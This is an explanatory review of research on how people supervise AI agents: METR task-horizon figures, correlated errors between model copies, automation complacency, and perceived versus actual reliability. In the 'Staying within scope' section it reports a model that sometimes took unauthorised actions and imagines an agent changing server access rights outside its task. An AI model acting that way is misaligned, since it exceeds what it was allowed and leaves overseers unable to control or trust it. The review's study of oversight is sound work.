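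In November 2026, METR extended its tests to much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, somewhat slower than the doubling time of 89 days that METR (2026) calculated in January for the period since 2024.

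If these headline figures are 50% horizons, as METR's usually are, an agent with a one-week horizon fails about half of the week-long tasks it attempts. A developer who hears that such an agent "can do a week's work" and accepts the result without reading it has roughly a 50% chance of accepting a failure.

The figures are also imprecise. Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but METR (2026) warns that they are not fully independent of the 50% horizons, because both come from a curve with only two adjustable parameters. Better results on an agent's hardest tasks can even lower its estimated 80% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for differences between equally long tasks changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

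Supervisors would usually want a success rate higher than 80%, but METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives no 99% horizon. Measuring very low failure rates requires many tasks. Hamilton estimates that detecting differences between failure rates of around 0.01% would take at least 10,000.

METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists some of the differences, which METR acknowledges. A program scores every task, no other agents are involved, and mistakes along the way rarely have consequences, unlike mistakes in a live billing system.

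Agents do worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests from the November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

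Results from real workplaces look weaker too. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's agents improved far more slowly on research tasks inside the company between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted, measured by the length of task they complete with 80% success. A supervisor who knows only the chart could therefore be right that agents outperform people on checkable coding tasks and still expect too much of an agent on her own work.

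### Staying within scope

An agent can be skilled at a task and still be unreliable in other ways. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, partly because the model sometimes did things it wasn't authorized to do.

A success rate like METR's wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem. The developer's agent could migrate every invoice correctly and also change the access rights on a server outside its task. If she counts only correct invoices, its record is perfect. She may be right to trust it with the migration but trust it far too much to leave other systems alone.

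### Copies of one model

The developer might ask a second copy of the agent to check its work for errors. If each copy misses 1% of problems, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.01% of them. But if the copies miss the same problems, both will miss 1% and the second copy adds nothing.

Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots because they are the same network, trained on the same data. Their answers can vary because the software usually picks each word with some randomness and the copies may receive different instructions, but neither changes what the model has learned. Two human reviewers, by contrast, have different training and experience, and they don't necessarily get tired at the same time.

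Repeated runs give some evidence that an agent tends to get the same result each time it tries a given task. Zhao reports an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of a model's runs on a METR task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Khanal and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and succeeded on all eight attempts 25% of the time. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have succeeded on all eight about 2% of the time.

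Both results show that a second run gives less new information than its supervisor might assume. If the model tends to overlook foreign-currency invoices, the developer could run the migration ten times and get ten matching reports, all with the same invoices missing. Neither result proves that the copies made identical mistakes, because an agent can fail the same task in eight different ways, and some of the agreement comes from tasks that it solves every time.

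## Do people watch a system less when it is accurate and steady?

People miss more of an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant than when it varies, at least if they have other work to do. Higher reliability probably also makes them miss more of them, but experiments on this have had conflicting results.

An agent's accuracy and its steadiness could separately affect how closely people watch it, so evidence about the effect of one isn't evidence about the other. An agent that gets 80% of its work right every day is steady but not especially accurate, while one that gets between 95% and 100% right, depending on the day, is more accurate but less steady. Not tiring is a form of steadiness, while outperforming people is a matter of accuracy.

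### Constant and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the closest laboratory test of steadiness. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment, which had 24 participants, in more detail.

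Participants did three tasks at once in the simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The third task was to watch four gauges for faults, with help from an automated system. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, each shifting a gauge's pointer away from its normal position. Usually the automation turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

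The automation caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every ten-minute block for some participants and 9 (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two rates from one block to the next. The constant and varying conditions therefore had the same average reliability, about 72%, and differed only in steadiness.

The researchers told all participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. They expected the constant groups to do worse because of what the psychologist Ellen Langer called "premature cognitive commitment", in which a person forms a fixed view of a device early on and later encounters that fit the view reinforce it.

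In the first ten minutes, the two conditions did not differ significantly. In every later block, people with varying automation caught more of its failures, and the gap grew. They were catching over 80% after the fourth block, while people with constant automation stayed at a low level. Both groups had caught a similarly high share of faults during practice, when they did the whole task by hand, so the gap was not due to the constant groups being worse at reading gauges.

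The researchers switched off the gauge automation for the last 20 minutes. The constant groups improved but didn't catch up with the others.

The simulator's design may have helped a good first impression of the automation to last. The pointer jumped back to the centre when a participant caught a fault, but missed faults corrected themselves after ten seconds. Someone who missed most of the automation's failures would therefore have had little sign of it, much like a supervisor whose agent fails silently.

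In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They caught failures very efficiently, and equally well whether the automation was constant or varying, so steadiness alone was not enough to make them miss failures.

### From gauges to agents

The experiment fits the argument about tireless agents quite well, because an agent that works equally well all day resembles the constant automation, while a colleague who is sharp in the morning and slow by late afternoon resembles the varying kind. If the result carries over, a supervisor would watch the colleague more closely than the agent, even if both made the same number of mistakes in a week.

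But the varying automation alternated between missing two faults in one ten-minute block and seven in the next. The radiologists in Krupinski's study got only slightly worse over a day's reading. A decline that small might not keep a supervisor alert in the same way, and she might not even notice it.

Participants in the simulator had ten seconds to respond, whereas a developer supervising an agent can usually stop it, reread a proposed change and run a test, which should make her job easier. But an agent can fail silently, while every failure in the simulator was visible to anyone who looked at the right gauge.

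Agents are not all that steady, because their capabilities are uneven. If varying reliability keeps people watching, this unevenness should help, but only if the supervisor can see it. An agent that fails without any visible sign will seem steady to her. The experiment can't separate the effects of actual and perceived steadiness, because its researchers measured what people caught and not how steady they believed the system was.

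### Does higher accuracy have the same effect?

In the flight simulator, the level of reliability made no difference. People whose automation missed seven faults per block caught about the same share of them as people whose automation missed two, which Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. Merritt and colleagues summarise the 1993 study as finding the most complacency when reliability was both high and constant, but the 1992 account supports only the claim about constant reliability. With 24 people spread over four schedules, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of reliability level.

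Merritt and colleagues cite several experiments in which people were more complacent with highly reliable systems, particularly when they got no explanation of the system's behaviour. In another experiment they cite, people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. They looked at the system's reliability, the complexity of the displays, and people's trust in and experience with the system. They also tested whether people could catch a failure that occurred only once in three sessions, which is closer to a good agent's record than two failures every ten minutes. People monitored the displays less well as their trust in the system rose.

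In a more recent experiment on advice rather than monitoring, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 36 students judged 1,200 times whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. The students worked alone in one session. In the others, an on-screen character suggested answers that were right either 82% or 50% of the time. The students were no faster with the more accurate suggestions than they were alone, and wrong suggestions slowed them down, so most of them seem to have kept looking at the shapes.

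Before analysing the results, however, Zhang and colleagues removed four students, a ninth of the sample, whose accuracy fell below 50% on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong. They took this as a sign that the students weren't engaged in the task. But there were only two possible answers, so these four usually gave the wrong answer that the aid had suggested. This looks like automation bias, and excluding them for it makes the remaining students seem more independent than the full group was.

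In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues mixed aids of different reliability at random, and reliability then affected performance less. People apparently respond to how reliable a system is only when they have a chance to learn it, as they do when its reliability is steady.

When a system is very accurate, the effects of its accuracy and its steadiness are hard to tell apart. Suppose the simulator's automation had caught 99% of faults. With 16 faults per block and independent failures, it would have missed none in about 85% of blocks. If its true rate had moved between 98.5% and 99.5%, a participant would have needed to see hundreds of faults to notice. A very accurate agent therefore looks steady even when its accuracy varies, so a supervisor's response to it will usually reflect both its accuracy and its apparent steadiness.

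### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, reports the best-known recent experiment on how an AI's accuracy affects the people using it. The paper begins with a mathematical model in which a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions, even though nobody in the model is careless or misinformed.

A recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good. The AI gives a score s between 0 and 1, and a number a sets its precision. When a is 1, the scores are random. As a grows, good candidates' scores move towards 1 and bad candidates' towards 0. If half of all candidates are good, the chance that a candidate with score s is good is

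P = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)).

The recruiter can follow the score without effort, or spend effort C to study the application and get the right answer for certain. Studying is worth the effort only when P lies between C and 1 − C, which means she is still unsure enough after seeing the score.

Suppose studying costs a tenth of what a right answer is worth, so C is 0.1. The model then gives these results:

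| Precision (a) | AI's accuracy alone | Applications she studies | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 0.7% |

The recruiter makes more mistakes with the second AI than with the first because she hands over many more decisions to a system that is still wrong fairly often. With the third AI, she checks even less but makes the fewest mistakes. In the model, then, a better AI leads to more mistakes only in a middle range of accuracy. Even there, this doesn't necessarily mean she is wrong to check less, because by her own measure she is better off each time the AI improves.

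To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and gave each 44 job applications. They had to pick out the applicants with enough mathematical ability for a software job. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time.

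He also told the recruiters how accurate their AI was. They assessed the first four applications alone and the next eight with the AI's recommendations, and after each one they learned whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32, which they assessed without feedback. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate made less accurate decisions than those whose AI was 75% accurate. They also spent less time and effort on the applications and were more likely to accept the AI's choice. More experienced recruiters accounted for the difference. They improved on the less accurate AI's advice, but with the more accurate AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

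This is good evidence that people put in less effort when they know their AI is better, but it is less clear that reduced effort fully explains the worse decisions. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, discusses the experiment when asking whether it is better for the human to be asleep at the wheel. The question is reasonable because a recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time. If the group with the 75% AI did no better than that, the group with the better AI could have matched or beaten it by accepting every recommendation. In that case, people with the better AI must have overruled some correct recommendations as well as followed some wrong ones.

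Collins also quotes a popular account by the writer Ethan Mollick, in which recruiters with high-quality AI became "less skilled in their own judgment". But an hour's work on 44 applications can't really show that people lost skill, only that they used their judgement less.

### Where the attention goes

The recruiters saved effort, but the people in the flight simulator had other tasks that needed it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains complacency by people's limited attention. When a manual task competes with an automated one, people tend to attend to the manual task. Complacency therefore appears mainly when people have several things to do. The review finds it in experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not remove it.

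The single-task condition of the 1993 study and recordings of eye movements both directly support this account. Merritt and colleagues report that operators who missed the automation's errors looked at its part of the screen less than operators who caught them. Gouraud and colleagues add that people look at the underlying information less often when automation is running than when they do the job by hand.

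Professional crews can lose track of an automated system in the same way. Gouraud and colleagues describe the crash of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 in clear weather. The crew were absorbed in a cockpit light and didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. At that moment, this distraction mattered more than any trust they placed in the autopilot.

The account has a gap, though. If people with constant automation were moving attention from the gauges to the joystick and fuel tasks, they should have done better at those tasks, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in either. People with varying automation caught far more failures, apparently without doing worse at the other tasks.

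Perhaps the experiment was too small to detect the effect, or perhaps the attention people saved didn't go to the other tasks. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacent people may give it to thoughts unrelated to the work. They acknowledge that the causation could also run the other way, with mind wandering making people more willing to leave things to the machine.

If the attentional account is right, the developer will check the agent's work least well when she writes release notes or answers messages while it runs. Giving her nothing else to do would help, at least for half an hour. It might not help for a whole afternoon, because Mackworth's observers also had only one task and still missed more double jumps as time went on.

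### Watching without acting

Some researchers have tried to prevent complacency by putting the automated task in the middle of the screen, where people can hardly avoid looking at it. According to Merritt and colleagues, this didn't work. A test-track study at Volvo Cars shows more clearly that looking isn't enough to prevent complacency.

The result is often retold in a single sentence. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, says that almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car crash straight into an object. A reader could easily assume that these drivers had stopped watching the road.

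*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three experiments in which 106 drivers used highly reliable automation that they were supposed to supervise. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in their path. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

Reminders from the car kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers also tried telling drivers explicitly about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Neither measure prevented the crashes. The drivers who crashed apparently expected the car to deal with the danger. The paper concludes that drivers need to understand that they must act, in addition to seeing the danger.

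By the definitions used so far, these drivers were hardly complacent, because they were monitoring. Their mistake is closer to automation bias, since they failed to respond to a problem that the machine didn't respond to either. The distinction matters for measuring oversight of agents. Even if a log shows that the developer opened every proposed change and kept each one on screen for a minute, she could have read a command that deletes the wrong folder and assumed that the agent had a reason for it.

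The study also shows that the attentional account can't explain every failure to step in. Competing work may draw people's eyes away from an automated system, but people can also fail to step in while looking at it.

### Out of practice

Even a supervisor who watches closely and is ready to act may no longer be able to do the job, as the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate most of the work and leave people the parts they can't automate. Those people no longer practise the skills involved, yet they must step in when something rare and serious goes wrong, so they need more training than before.

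People can lose the skill to spot a system's mistakes regardless of how much they trust it or check its work. Suppose the developer used to write two database migrations a month and now supervises an agent that writes them. After a year, she might read its work as carefully as ever but spot fewer mistakes because she has forgotten how migrations go wrong. A more accurate agent makes this worse because it gives her fewer reasons to do any of the work herself. The Straits Times notes that airline pilots sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills.

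Laboratory studies show a similar problem that appears sooner. Gouraud and colleagues cite experiments in which people reacted more slowly and less accurately after researchers removed them from control of a system. In other experiments, air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts. Skills don't fade in an hour or two, so these people had probably lost track of the current situation.

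Onnasch and colleagues (2014) conducted a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the effects of automating more of a task. In routine operation, more automation improved performance and reduced people's workload. When the automation failed, however, people performed worse and understood the situation less well if it had been doing more of the task. These losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

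That last result is relevant to agents because they choose actions and usually carry them out. But the meta-analysis is about how much the automation does, not how accurate or steady it is. A spelling checker and an agent that rewrites whole documents could both be right 99% of the time, but going by these results, a writer would be less prepared for the agent's mistakes. If people give an agent more work because it has become more accurate, and then check it less, we can't tell from that alone which change caused the decline.

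### Systems that almost never fail

The automation in the laboratory studies performed poorly. The "highly reliable" version in the flight simulator missed one fault in eight, and the better AI in the recruiter experiment was wrong about 15% of the time. Few developers would let an agent with that record run a billing system unsupervised. If good agents fail much less often, these studies may show little about the people who supervise them.

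The studies probably underestimate the share of failures that people miss when failures are rarer. Someone who sees two failures every ten minutes is reminded that failures happen far more often than someone who sees one a month. The studies of visual search found that people also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a machine's help. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit how well people and automation perform together even if the automation were 99% to 100% reliable, though they did not test this.

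Gouraud and colleagues report that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours underestimate the chance of an error and trust the system too much. Such operators could work a whole career without seeing a failure, so they would never learn from experience alone that their estimate is too low.

Experiments with a single, late failure come closer to this situation. In the Volvo study, drivers had half an hour of highly reliable automation before the object appeared. In a simulated process-control task, people used a decision aid that was perfect for several trials and then either stopped working or gave wrong advice. Wrong advice hurt their accuracy much more than losing the aid did. When an agent crashes, its supervisor knows she has to take over, but she gets no such signal when it confidently reports that a migration is finished and it isn't.

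Other features of the laboratory could instead make people look more complacent than they would be at work. Missing a fault on a simulated gauge had no consequences for participants, and someone handling real invoices may try harder. Participants also couldn't slow the simulator down when they fell behind.

Laboratory results make the number of errors that get through look worse than it is with a good agent. As the earlier figures for rare targets suggested, a supervisor can miss a larger share of a better agent's errors and still let fewer through, even if she stops checking altogether. If an agent fails on 10 of 1,000 tasks, a supervisor who checks nothing would let through 10 errors. Over the same number of tasks, a supervisor who caught half the failures of automation as poor as the simulator's better version would let through about 63.

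## Is it perceived or actual reliability that drives over-trust?

Perceived reliability is the more direct cause of over-trust. People follow the same output more readily if they believe it comes from a more accurate system, and they sometimes follow a system that is almost always wrong. Actual reliability matters because it shapes what people see and therefore believe. It may also change what they do without changing how much they say they trust the system.

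Everyday experience can't separate perceived from actual reliability. A developer who trusts a good agent has usually both seen it do well and heard that it does. Dell'Acqua's experiment has the same problem, because the recruiters with the more accurate AI knew it was more accurate. To find out which matters, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. They can describe one system in different ways, or give everyone the same description and change how often the system is right. They can also let people watch a system fail and see whether they still follow its advice.

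### One system, several descriptions

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) gave 1,994 people information about 40 real speed dates and asked them to predict whether one person would want to see the other again. After each guess, people saw a computer model's prediction and could change their own. Some had heard that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time, and the rest had heard nothing about its accuracy. The stated accuracies were true, because the researchers had built four models that reached them on a larger set of dates. All four models made the same predictions for these 40.

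When people disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer more often if they had heard that it was 90% or 95% accurate. After 20 dates, they learned their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated accuracy still affected how often people switched after that, but it accounted for only 1.4% of the variation, down from about 6% before the feedback.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. People who saw it get all 20 right still followed it more if they had heard that it was 90% accurate than if they had heard 60%. For people who saw it get 55% right, the accuracy they had heard no longer made a significant difference.

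In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates. On the last 20, everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right, but people who had seen the model do better earlier followed it more. Since its actual reliability was now the same for everyone, the difference must have come from how reliable people believed it was. Anyone who expected a perfect second half after seeing a perfect first half was over-trusting the model.

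People also seem to have compared the model with themselves. In the first experiment, only 68 of the 1,994 participants did at least as well as the model on the first 20 dates. People then agreed with it more on the last 20, even those who had been told it was 95% accurate and then learned that its accuracy had been 80%. Yin and colleagues suggest that people trusted the model more because it had outperformed them. This supports the third step of the argument about agents, in which people notice that a system outperforms them.

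The support is limited because the analysis was exploratory and one group didn't fit the pattern. When the model had a stated accuracy of 90% but got only 55% right, people who had scored even lower did not follow it significantly more afterwards. A system can apparently outperform people without gaining their trust if its accuracy falls far enough below what was stated.

Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations*, gave people more time to learn, running one experiment over two days and another over four. In a simulated warehouse job, people did two tasks at once with help from automation that was right 75% of the time. Barg-Walkow and Rogers told them it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time.

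People first expected the automation to be as reliable as they had heard it was. Those who had heard 60% underestimated its reliability throughout, while those who had heard 90% lowered their estimates to about the true figure of 75% after the first day. According to Zhang and colleagues, people who had heard the correct figure also ended up underestimating the automation. The people who had heard the exaggerated figure therefore ended up with the most accurate view.

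The effect of the exaggeration presumably wore off because people could see the automation make mistakes. An agent's supervisor often can't see its mistakes, so the effect of an exaggerated claim about an agent could last much longer.

The groups in the warehouse job differed little in how much they used the automation, even though they disagreed about how good it was. This seems to conflict with the speed-dating result. It may be that people with two jobs to do will use an aid they doubt because they don't have time to manage without it. The developer with a five o'clock deadline is under similar time pressure.

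Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also found that people do not always act on what they believe about a model. They repeated the speed-dating task and showed people how confident the model was in each prediction. People thought a more confident model was more likely to be right, but they did not reliably follow it more or report more trust in it. The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people had observed affected both how much they followed it and how much they said they trusted it. Rechkemmer and Yin consider the weight people gave to observed accuracy potentially irrational, because it was based on so few dates.

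*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that people trying to spot deception trusted a machine's predictions more when they came with a statement of accuracy, even if the stated accuracy was only 50%. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust, so the effect may not be dependable.

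Understanding the accuracy figure may not be enough either. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make a system's accuracy easier to understand but did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately.

### Reliability that changes without notice

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, changed the system instead of its description. Participants looked at images of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and said which colour was more common. They then saw an automated aid's answer and could change their own. The researchers told everyone that the aid was not always accurate.

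For one group, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 300 images, in steps of ten points every 50 images. For the other group, it fell from 100% to 50% in the same steps. Trust did not change significantly in either group, although it should have risen in the first and fallen in the second if it followed actual reliability. In an earlier, similar experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving.

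People's behavior followed the aid's reliability more closely than their statements did. When the aid disagreed with them, people in the improving group became slightly more likely to switch to its answer, and people in the declining group became slightly less likely to. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between them was.

This could happen even if people didn't know how reliable the aid was overall. Suppose a person gets 60% of the images right on her own and feels less sure about the ones she gets wrong. A perfect aid disagrees with her only when she is wrong, which is when she is most willing to switch. An aid that is right half the time also disagrees with her when she is right and feels sure. She will therefore switch more often with the perfect aid, even if she thinks the two aids are equally good. Holland and colleagues did not test this explanation, but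 it shows how actual reliability could affect reliance without changing perceived reliability.

The experiment has two weaknesses. People never learned whether their answers were right, so they had little opportunity to notice that the aid was changing. The researchers also excluded 59 of the 139 participants because their first answers were barely better than chance, though those people may have needed the aid most.

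Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, addressed the first weakness by telling people the right answer after every image. Trust still did not follow reliability. People who started with a perfect aid reported more trust throughout the experiment, even though their aid was right only half the time by the end. Their own accuracy also followed the aid's reliability more closely than the other group's, which suggests they relied on it more.

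A good start therefore seems to have a lasting effect, much as was expected of constant automation in the flight simulator study. For the developer, ten clean proposals in the morning could affect how she treats the hundredth, even if the work has since become harder and the agent is failing more often.

People in the speed-dating experiments responded to the accuracy they observed, but people in the colour experiments didn't. This may be because the speed-dating experiments showed the model's score as a single number. People judging colours had to work it out from 300 separate answers, and a ten-point fall means only five more mistakes in 50 images. A supervisor who reads an agent's actions one at a time is in a position closer to that of the people judging colours.

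The wording of the question people are asked about trust may also matter. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated X-ray task in which an aid's reliability fell from 100% to 80%, rose from 60% to 80%, or stayed at 80%. People did adjust their estimates of its reliability, especially those who had started with high expectations. Someone may lower her estimate of how often a system is right and still give the same answer when asked whether she can trust it.

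Correcting a system's mistakes may lower trust more than a drop in its accuracy does. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who gave a system feedback on its image detection trusted it less than people who didn't, while changes in its accuracy had no detectable effect on trust.

Very large differences in accuracy do seem to affect trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right about 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. People followed the more accurate ones more, and accuracy mattered more than whether the explanations reflected how the classifier worked. Differences that large are easy to notice, but a supervisor is more likely to face a choice between agents that are right 98% and 99% of the time.

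### Following a system that is wrong

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a meeting room, and half of them saw it do this badly. A few minutes later, the researchers released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot offered to guide people out. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it go wrong. In a smaller follow-up test, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

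This could mean that evidence of poor reliability has no effect on trust, but there are other explanations. People who know they are in an experiment may not believe that the building is on fire, or may assume that the researchers want them to follow the robot. They might also have thought that a robot that was bad at finding meeting rooms could still be good at evacuations. If so, they took the robot's failure into account but misjudged how far it carried over to another task.

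*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 3,132 people in five experiments. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Only some participants could see its answers.

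In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could ask it declined only 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions where accuracy earned no money, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%, so the AI led some people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right.

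They were also much more confident in their answers, averaging 76 out of 100 with the AI and about 30 without it. Programmers can be similarly confident in faulty code that an AI helped them write.

The lack of a penalty for wrong answers does not fully explain why people followed the AI. When people earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they asked the AI for slightly less advice and got more answers right. But in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, people with the AI still declined to answer only 7% of the time, against 39% for people without it.

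The AI was close to useless on these questions, so its actual reliability can't explain why people followed it. They may have been influenced by their general opinion of AI, or perhaps by having an answer available when they had none of their own. The confidence ratings don't settle this, because they measured how sure people were of their answers, not how often they thought the AI was right.

People may also have had good reason to expect an AI to know about films. Marcoccia and colleagues report that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly. The experiment tested an unusual case in which a sensible general expectation was wrong. Their trust in the AI still counts as over-trust, because the definition concerns the task at hand, but it doesn't show that people would trust any AI regardless of its record.

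Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied whether an AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, even after it had made errors. Neither incentives nor time pressure removed the effect.

Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. People with a more favourable attitude to AI were less likely to correct wrong suggestions. This fits the idea that perception matters in its own right, although the researchers couldn't randomly assign attitudes, and people who like AI may differ in other ways. People also corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. That need not involve trust, because someone can suspect that a suggestion is wrong and still leave it alone to save work.

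### Trusting a good system too little

Zhang and colleagues report that people tend to underestimate the reliability of automation that is good but imperfect. One explanation is the "perfect automation schema", the expectation that a machine will never make a mistake. People who hold this expectation overreact when the machine does make one and rely on it less, even if they would do better with its help.

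Yin and colleagues cite several experiments that fit this pattern. In some, people stopped trusting an algorithm after they saw it make a mistake, even though its predictions were better than people's. In a simulated factory, people learned roughly how accurate a quality-monitoring system was, but its failures affected their trust more than its successes did.

If people overreact to the failures they see and miss the rest, their trust may depend more on how visible an agent's errors are than on how many it makes. An agent that crashes on 2% of its tasks could get too little trust, while one that silently produces wrong results on 5% could get too much and seem the more reliable of the two.

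Something besides reliability may also explain how people use a system. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed British railway signallers as they supervised automation that sets routes for trains. The signallers can set a route themselves or switch the automation off for a section of track. Balfe and colleagues recorded what each signaller did for 90 minutes and then asked how far he agreed with 19 statements about the automation.

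Some signallers spent 1% of their time intervening and others as much as 19%. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that they understood how the automation worked and why it made its decisions, and these were the strongest differences between the two groups. But they were also more likely to agree that they trusted the automation and could rely on it to function as it should, so perceived reliability also mattered.

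The study can't show that understanding matters more than actual reliability. All the signallers supervised the same well-established system, so its actual reliability probably didn't differ enough between them to explain much. The analysis also included only 19 people. Comparing 19 statements with three kinds of behaviour would produce about three differences by chance, although Balfe and colleagues found nine.

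The study does suggest that people can have a better reason to rely on a system than its overall success rate. A signaller who understands the automation can predict when it will choose the wrong route and step in only then. He may trust it a great deal in ordinary conditions and very little when several trains are late. The study found no relationship between trust and how much the signallers watched the system, so those who intervened less hadn't necessarily stopped paying attention.

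### How perception drifts from the facts

Even a supervisor who pays attention to an agent's record can come to think too highly of it. Suppose the developer's agent gets 5% of its tasks wrong, and she notices 40% of the errors. If she counts everything else as correct, the error rate she sees is

0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 2%.

She has counted honestly and still believes the agent makes fewer than half the errors it actually makes. This is a milder version of the earlier example in which nine out of ten errors were silent.

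The gap can then widen even if the agent doesn't change. If the 2% leads her to trust the agent more and check less carefully, she might notice only 20% of its errors, and the rate she sees would fall to 1%. If that reassures her further and she notices only 10%, it would fall to 0.5%, a quarter of what she saw at the start. The agent could even get worse while appearing to improve. If its actual error rate rose to 8% and she noticed 20% of its errors, she would see 1.6%, still less than the original 2%.

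Checking fewer tasks lowers her estimate of the error rate only if she treats unchecked work as correct or checks less carefully. Suppose she checks a random 200 of 1,000 tasks and still notices 40% of the errors in them. The 200 tasks contain about 10 errors, and she finds 4. If she divides by the 200 tasks she checked, she gets 2%, as before. If she divides by all 1,000, which treats the unchecked tasks as correct, she gets 0.4%.

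She can also overestimate the agent's reliability through luck, even if every failure is obvious. An agent that fails 2% of the time has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of completing 50 independent runs without a failure. Fifty clean runs are therefore weak evidence that an agent never fails, since at the usual 95% confidence level they rule out only failure rates above about 6%. If she notices only 40% of failures, the 36% chance of seeing none in 50 runs rises to about 67%.

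If 100 developers each ran this agent 50 times, about 36 of them would see a perfect record, even if every failure were visible. Some would probably tell their colleagues, who would then overestimate the agent before they had used it. Holland and Neyedli's results suggest that a good first impression can be hard to change.

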